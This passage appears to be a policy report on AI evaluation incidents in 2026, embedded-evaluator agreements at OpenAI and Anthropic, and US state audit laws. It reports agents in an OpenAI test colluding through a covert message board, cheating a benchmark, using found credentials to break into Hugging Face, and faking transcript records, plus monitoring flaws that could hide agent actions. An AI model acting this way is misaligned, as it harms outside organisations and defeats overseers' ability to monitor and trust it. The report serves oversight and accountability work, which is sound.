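The companies have described the fault differently. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, whereas Anthropic said that both sides could have checked the connection and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes as though it were solely responsible, but that doesn't settle who is legally liable. Neither Anthropic, in its July disclosure, nor OpenAI, in its August post, said who would compensate the organisations that the models attacked.

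Testing contracts may not settle the question either. The commentary in SC Media argues that they cover the particular engagement (targets, excluded systems, when to stop) but assume that the environment works as both parties believe. It says customers should have a right to learn, months later if necessary, whether their tests used a configuration later found to be faulty. This would require evaluators to record the version and configuration used for each test and who approved it.

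It would be fair to make each party responsible for what it controls. The evaluator builds the network, so it should be responsible for isolating it. The provider decides to supply a model without its usual safeguards, so it should confirm that the network is isolated before handing the model over. In Anthropic's case, the provider also held the transcripts that revealed the attacks. Requiring each side by contract to check the other's work would take longer, but it might have caught a fault that apparently went unnoticed from January to July.

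### How much of the objection remains

These incidents show that an assessment can cause the harm it is meant to detect, but they do not show that outside evaluators are the cause. The internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face ran in what OpenAI calls a highly isolated environment. Anthropic also found that models had exploited misconfigurations in its own test environments, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

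Anthropic's records give the objection some support. All four known attacks by its models happened in an outside firm's environments, and the search of 481 million transcripts, which included many internal tests, found no others as serious. But a single fault at Irregular could explain most of that pattern, and nobody has published how many comparable cyber tests providers ran internally and externally, so we can't compare how often attacks happened in each.

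The stronger part of the objection is that when a provider sends a model to an outside firm, each side can assume the other has sealed the network. Anthropic and Irregular seem to have made this assumption about each other. The provider also sees less of what is happening. Anthropic admitted that its containment work before July had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones, and that it had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterwards.

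The danger is greater when providers share a firm, because a fault at a firm that serves four providers can cause accidents at all of them. The earlier arithmetic about five auditors assumed that their failures were independent. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later disclosures by Meta and Google add less evidence of a pattern than they seem to, because they trace back to the same firm.

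These are reasons to inspect test environments more closely, and outsiders can do some of that work. The US guidance recommends that independent auditors assess an operator's controls, monitoring and incident detection. Providers could also host the environment themselves and let the evaluator supply the tasks, but they would then need a way to hide the tasks from their own staff.

### What a pause costs

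Stopping the tests prevents accidents, but it also means they produce no new evidence. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations for at most 39 days. AISI paused only its highest-risk cyber evaluations, but was not ready to resume most activity until about nine weeks after the incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Providers kept releasing models in the meantime, including GPT-6 Astra, which came out while AISI's highest-risk tests were still paused.

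Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not shown that its models could misbehave this badly. It later recreated parts of the incidents in tests with simulated targets. In one of these tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A provider that gave up cyber evaluations would not know that the problem had shrunk but not disappeared.

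Since those targets were simulated, evaluators can collect some of this evidence without endangering anyone. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was a simulation, so they could behave better or worse on a real network. Anthropic therefore still allows some tests with internet access, and decides with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope.

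## Outside investigators and embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal OpenAI test. OpenAI later let three outside researchers into its offices to study what the agents had done and why. By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to have evaluators work inside their companies for longer periods, though on very different terms.

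### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. OpenAI's test used ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives each agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability and asks it to capture a flag by exploiting that vulnerability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from each other. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs have no exploit of the intended kind. As a result, many agents had an impossible task and looked for ways to cheat.

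The agents all installed software from a shared repository called Artifactory. Some noticed traces of other agents' downloads there and began leaving messages in directory names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

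On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped that other ExploitGym runs stored on the platform would show how the scorer worked. The next morning, one agent discovered that a malicious dataset could make a Hugging Face server return unrelated data, and by the afternoon another was running its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was out of scope, mostly because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

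### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR hired on contract, was then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. On 29 July they agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only in testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
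4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, the training that had produced the behaviour, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR had proposed a broader inquiry covering the root causes in training and the likely effect of the countermeasures. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

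OpenAI had planned for two days of work on its premises but invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. This selection was useful for reconstructing the attack but misleading about how common the behaviour was, because agents that took no part would rarely appear in it. In a private report, the investigators pointed out the gaps in the selection. For their last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for the message board.

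The investigators then tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it because fragments were missing. The test was a good one because it didn't rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were complete, though it did rely on OpenAI's copy of the message board.

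Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Disabling the model was sensible after it had attacked another company, but it also prevented outsiders from rerunning the scenario with different instructions to see what made the agents stop. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, received it on several occasions, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

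The investigators also depended on OpenAI for computing power. OpenAI's filters against hacking requests blocked some of their analysis until the company switched the filters off. Their initial limit of 40 million tokens (fragments of words) per minute was too low for the volume of data, and OpenAI eventually raised it to 400 million. METR took no payment for the investigation but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

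### What the investigators could and could not establish

In six days, three people established who had taken part, how the agents had organised themselves, and why they had attacked Hugging Face. They also found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked part of the record so that the agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes they found were small tests, but they could not rule out more skilful fakes.

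The investigators had similar doubts about the message board. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. An agent could have deleted messages before the copy was made, though the investigators thought this unlikely to have changed the record much. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed nothing to contradict this.

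A larger weakness was how the investigators read the transcripts. Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages, overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them, but said they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time they had without it. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt later said publicly that the field lacks good methods for understanding groups of agents. More access would not have solved that problem, though more time would have allowed more checking by hand.

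OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model had been trained and used. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. Readers can't check this, but both METR and OpenAI vouch for it.

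The investigators' most troubling admission, made in a footnote, is that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but a company that can decline the next investigation has some influence over the current one, whatever the contract terms. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the terms and suggested legislation to require access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes.

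### A parallel review of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also tried a different arrangement, in which each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the premises.

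The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

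In return for seeing the code, METR and Redwood accepted stricter limits on publication than in the Hugging Face investigation. Some secrecy was reasonable while the security holes were open, but there is less reason for it once they are closed, and saying that something was redacted rarely helps an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Promises in September

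On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and pledged that Anthropic would admit them. He wrote that they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, with what he called "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

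Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators should not do other significant business with the companies they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported.

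Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, does not meet that last condition. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, which is also the best argument for separating the evaluation from the sale of Anthropic's products.

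On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no rules for how the reviews should work, so each company chooses its reviewer and decides what access the reviewer needs.

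### The agreements compared

Anthropic announced a much stronger agreement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices.

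METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic may move it up after its current review.

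OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models, and OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it sees | Staff it may speak to | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
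| Faculty, at Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's, with details still open in October | Staff interviews promised | Anthropic | Unsettled in October |
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | METR | METR; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | No terms reported | No terms reported | Anthropic must approve |
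| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff | No terms reported | Apollo writes two reports; OpenAI may redact |
| METR, at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | No terms reported | METR | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents | Pre-approved researchers | No terms reported | Transluce, but it may not publish results on internal-only models |
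| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internals of models, including during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | No terms reported | Goodfire will publish what it learns; OpenAI may redact |

The entries for METR under "who pays" rest on its general policy of taking no payment from AI companies.

OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Employees can talk to each other without clearing the conversation, but if someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four could really talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for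 such evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The engagements are also short and narrow. Transluce has six weeks, and it and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. METR may set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. Apollo has six people and four months to test four claims about whether models subvert their developer's intentions:

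- training did not reward subversion;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- their reasoning would give it away if they tried.

The four assessments cover sensible topics, but thezvi points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as a compliance review would. The second Transluce assessment may come closest to such a review, because it would cover how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI nevertheless says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro. At Anthropic, METR's remit already includes the company's practices.

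Goodfire's work is even further from an audit. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings, and will use them to debug and improve models. This may well make the models safer, but an outsider who helps build a system is badly placed to certify it afterwards.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR remains at Anthropic by invitation. Bank examiners have a legal right to be in the bank, which can't choose them or ask them to leave.

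### Why evaluators are in a weak position

Evaluators have little power to bargain for better terms. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in the five business days before the model's release but got four. Under a voluntary industry standard for evaluations, at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms". An evaluator that refuses a company's terms loses its access, and the company can ask someone else.

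Evaluators also have ties to AI companies that don't involve money. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on the project that the disclosure covered had close personal relationships with company employees. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary of METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. By one industry estimate, only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, so personal ties are hard to avoid, though commercial ties like Accenture's are easier to avoid.

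### Trade secrets, security and bad news

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals or reveal it in their reports. At least one existing contract bars publication of confidential information without the company's consent.

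Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions. The summer review of its monitoring system had departed from that practice.

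By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in the talks, and a week later it announced that it could not veto METR's findings. It evidently concluded that it could protect its secrets by withholding three categories of information and requiring narrow redactions. That weakens the case for giving developers a general right to approve reports, though Anthropic already knew METR well.

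One remedy under discussion was to have the company's employees watch evaluators. This is a reasonable precaution when an evaluator opens sensitive code, but it would ruin many interviews, because an employee who wants to report a broken promise is unlikely to do it in front of a colleague from the security team. The two activities need different rules, such as letting evaluators work on code under observation and talk to staff in private, without taking recordings or files from the conversation.

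The companies also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from simultaneously working at another. If the bar applied to whole organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the few experienced evaluators would have to choose between them. A bar on individuals would be much less restrictive, since METR could send separate teams and prevent them from sharing what they learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, which limit how many of its staff know a secret. A bar on simultaneous work wouldn't stop someone from remembering a training method and using it in their next job, so companies may also want a waiting period. The companies' own researchers also change employers, often to join a direct competitor.

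These measures protect trade secrets more than model weights. Company laptops that stay on the premises, like those OpenAI used in the summer, do more to prevent the theft of an evaluator's login. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly linked any theft of model weights to an embedded evaluator.

Model architecture is one of the hardest cases because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic keeps its architecture from METR because of the high risk of leaks. Some safety researchers worry about new architectures that let a model reason without writing down its steps, which would take away one of the best sources of evidence for evaluators and monitors. METR can still test how much of a model's reasoning is visible, but it may learn too late that a provider has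 chosen a design that hides more of it. A clear yes-or-no answer to a specific question about the design, with an explanation that METR could examine under supervision, would reveal less than the full architecture.

Redaction raises the same difficulty. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. A damaging finding about an unreleased model will often also be confidential, and Apollo would find it hard to prove which reason prompted the request. Apollo does have a useful right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. METR has a slightly stronger right at Anthropic, where it can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

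OpenAI also has some control over whether Apollo can report what employees tell it. Apollo may publish such information only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. The rule has some justification, because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence for a serious accusation. But when Apollo can't establish a point independently, it needs OpenAI's attestation to report what OpenAI's own staff have said. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest, so readers can at least learn that something is missing.

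### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access to employees is of little use if they are afraid to talk. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigation and had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, had wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

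The dismissals followed a suspected leak. On 1 September, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation and asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to The Wall Street Journal. Its security staff found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher on Signal. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any with people outside OpenAI.

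OpenAI first said that the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, as AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reported. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in a public letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It has not published the details.

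The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Wang said she was told she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

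Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without revealing more secrets, and privacy is a legitimate reason to say little about a dismissal. The three have an obvious interest in connecting their dismissal with their safety work. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice, since a thief who steals the phone finds less to read. But they also prevent a company from checking afterwards what an employee told an outsider, and OpenAI had not approved Signal for work. The spokeswoman said using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

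The effect on audits doesn't depend on which account is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders. Wang fears that employees won't tell auditors what is really going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A company could reduce that fear without giving up its secrets by writing down which channels staff may use, which subjects are off limits, and who decides unclear cases. It could also promise not to punish employees for anything they say within those rules. Korbak has asked for clear rules of this kind.

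He had also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI's new agreement with METR, signed in November, counts against that prediction, but its scope is narrower than METR wanted. All three former employees see its terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

### Internal auditors

A provider could avoid much of the dispute over secrets by using auditors it already employs. Banks and other large companies have an internal audit team that checks whether other departments follow the rules. The team reports to the board, usually through an audit committee, so that the managers whose work it examines do not control its findings.

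Internal auditors work within the company's security perimeter. They use its laptops, have passed its background checks and have no other company to carry secrets to while they work there. They therefore add very little to Δp, the chance of a compromise in the rule for deciding on access. A provider could let them see information it now withholds from METR or Apollo, such as model architecture and internal Slack messages. They could also stay for years, and would need less time to learn how the company works than an evaluator on a six-week visit.

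Internal auditors are less independent than outside ones. The company pays them and decides on their promotions, and their reports normally stay inside it. If they find that management released a model without a promised test, the board may correct the problem quietly or decide that the release was worth it. A common protection is to require the board's approval to dismiss the head of internal audit, but that doesn't help if the board wants to suppress the finding. The public and regulators would receive a better-informed attestation, but the provider would still be the one signing it.

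Internal and outside auditors can divide the work. In financial auditing, outside auditors may use internal auditors' work after evaluating and testing it. An AI company's internal auditors could read the architecture documents, internal messages and access logs, and record how they reached each conclusion. METR or a regulator could then choose a sample of those conclusions, inspect the evidence for them in a supervised room, and interview the internal auditors in private. The outside auditors would see fewer secrets than if they did the whole audit themselves. But they would need the right to inspect the evidence for any conclusion they chose, including those about architecture, because otherwise the company could keep evidence of its worst problems in files that only its own employees may open.

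## Audit laws in Illinois, California and New York, and the federal proposal

Auditors depend less on a provider's goodwill when they have a legal right to see evidence. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI providers. California and New York already had laws on frontier models, but these rely mainly on providers' own disclosures. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than the Illinois law and block all three states' rules.

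The four measures cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table compares their audit rules.

| Question | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit? | Nobody | Providers with annual revenue above $500 million, from 2028 | Providers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years |
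| Against what standard? | None | The law's own requirements, including the provider's framework | The provider's framework; for the largest providers, also whether the framework is good enough |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Not applicable | The provider, but the fee can't depend on the result | The same, though the largest providers must also hire a federally licensed verifier |
| What may the auditor see? | Not applicable | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Materials, records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the audit |
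| Who receives the report? | The public and state officials get the provider's own reports | The public, a state agency and the attorney general, all with redactions | The public gets a redacted version; the Commerce Department gets licensed verifiers' reports in full |
| What may the provider withhold? | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, from published documents | The same; it may also restrict how the auditor handles material | Much the same |
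| What if it refuses access? | Not applicable | No specific penalty; up to $1 million if no audit takes place, and $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million a day, and a court order |

### Published promises in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large providers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. The report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a provider can comply by reporting that none were. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes much the same duties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both with laws that rely on documents the provider creates.

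Under both laws, a provider can face a civil penalty for a materially false statement about its compliance, but neither law requires an auditor to check whether the statement is true.

Incident reports could alert the state to a problem the provider would rather keep quiet. However, Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. The law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. A provider that loses control of a model, or has its weights stolen, must report this under that heading only if someone is hurt.

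One argument for reporting the attack anyway is that the definition also covers a model that deceives its provider to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception, and some of the agents had faked parts of their transcripts. However, the known fakes were small experiments, so OpenAI could reasonably deny that they raised the risk of a catastrophe.

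Illinois uses nearly the same definition, so it probably would not have received a report either. For incidents that do qualify, Illinois requires a report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

### The audits that California and New York dropped

Earlier drafts of both laws required audits. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 called for annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement that September, shortly before the final vote. The first version of the RAISE Act also required an annual audit, but the version the legislature passed in June 2025 did not.

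Neither statute includes a reason for the change, but the most likely one is political. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required annual audits starting in 2026. He said he objected to regulating models by their size and cost rather than by how people use them. Still, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, had good reason to drop contested requirements from the second. Qualified auditors were also scarce in 2025, though a 2030 start date would have left time to train more.

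In September 2026, Newsom signed two more bills on outside assessment, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, gave the public a way to report their misconduct, and limited their ties to the companies they audit. SB 813 began as a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and, in the early drafts, would give providers a defence against some lawsuits.

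Neither draft required frontier providers to hire an auditor. Registration helps customers and regulators avoid bad auditors, but it doesn't get providers to give good ones access. Offering providers a defence against lawsuits is a stronger incentive. However, certifiers competing for providers' business may be too lenient, so such a scheme depends on the state removing lax certifiers.

### What Illinois requires

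The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, starts from the same published framework. From 2028, a large provider must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's framework section. That section requires the provider to follow its own framework, so the auditor mainly checks whether it did and has no mandate to judge whether the framework is adequate.

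The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the provider may have "a financial interest" in the other. This rules out an auditor that owns shares in the provider, but the law doesn't define the phrase, so it is less clear whether it rules out a commercial partner. For example, an Illinois court might have to decide whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic disqualifies Accenture's subsidiary Faculty from auditing Anthropic. The state doesn't license auditors, and a provider that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor for the next.

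In its report, the auditor must state whether the provider has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the provider's internal controls, and explain what information the auditor reviewed. The provider then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

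The state gets little more than the public does. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general receive the redacted report, and their right to request access is also subject to redactions. The law gives officials no routine way to obtain unredacted audit reports, though its drafters evidently expected them to obtain some, since it exempts any in the state's possession from public records requests.

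Under SB 315, an auditor can therefore check the provider's claims against its internal records instead of relying on its attestation. Officials still depend on a document that the provider has redacted. The auditor's signature makes that document more credible than the provider's word alone, but officials can't check the redactions.

### An auditor asks for network diagrams and access logs

Suppose a provider's framework promises that only 40 named employees can copy its unreleased model weights and that its security team reviews every copy. In 2028 the auditor asks for a year of access logs and diagrams of the network where the weights are stored. The provider objects that the diagrams would show an attacker what to target.

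The auditor has a good legal basis for the request. SB 315 requires the provider to describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", and to follow that framework. The diagrams show which machines can reach the weights, and the logs show who has copied them. Both are "reasonably necessary" because the auditor could not otherwise check whether the limit of 40 people works.

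The law names only one kind of material, the unredacted versions of documents the provider has published, but it introduces this example with "including, but not limited to". The provider could therefore make only a weak argument that the law doesn't cover network diagrams it has never published. A better argument is that the weights of a model already on sale are no longer "unreleased". The natural reading is that weights remain unreleased until the provider lets outsiders download them, but the law leaves some room for dispute.

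The provider may restrict notes and copies, impose confidentiality, forbid the auditor to take anything away, and require the auditor to read the diagrams on the provider's premises. The list of permitted precautions is open-ended, so the provider could probably also require escorts and ban personal devices. These precautions govern how the auditor handles the material, and nothing in the text allows the provider to withhold necessary material altogether because it is sensitive.

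Some precautions could still keep an auditor from finding problems. If 1% of the entries in a large log show unapproved copies, an auditor who reads 100 random entries has a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 entries, the chance is 95%. If a provider allows only one supervised afternoon and no notes, the auditor may read closer to 100 entries than 300, and SB 315 sets no minimum time for an audit. A sensible compromise would let the auditor choose the entries and keep notes in a locked room at the provider's office until the report is finished.

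If the provider refuses access outright, the law gives the auditor no way to seek a ruling from a regulator or judge, but the auditor can report the refusal. The section under audit requires the provider to grant access, so a refusal is a deviation from the law, and the auditor must describe it if it is material. The provider would struggle to justify redacting a sentence that says only that it withheld its access logs. The auditor can also decline to certify that the provider complied.

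The attorney general could then sue for a civil penalty. The law penalises a provider that fails to have an audit performed but doesn't mention obstructing the auditor, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary evidence doesn't count. If that argument succeeded, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million, which a provider with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in in less than half an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its turnover for obstructing an evaluation.

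Employees who work on critical safety incidents may report a violation to the attorney general, and the provider may not punish them for it if they had reasonable cause. An employee who knew that the missing logs showed unapproved copies could therefore tell the state. SB 315 gives the auditor no similar protection, and the provider's confidentiality terms might discourage the auditor from contacting the state.

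### The FRONTIER Act

Six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from June, had the same licensed verifiers audit compliance and judge adequacy, two tasks that the FRONTIER Act separates.

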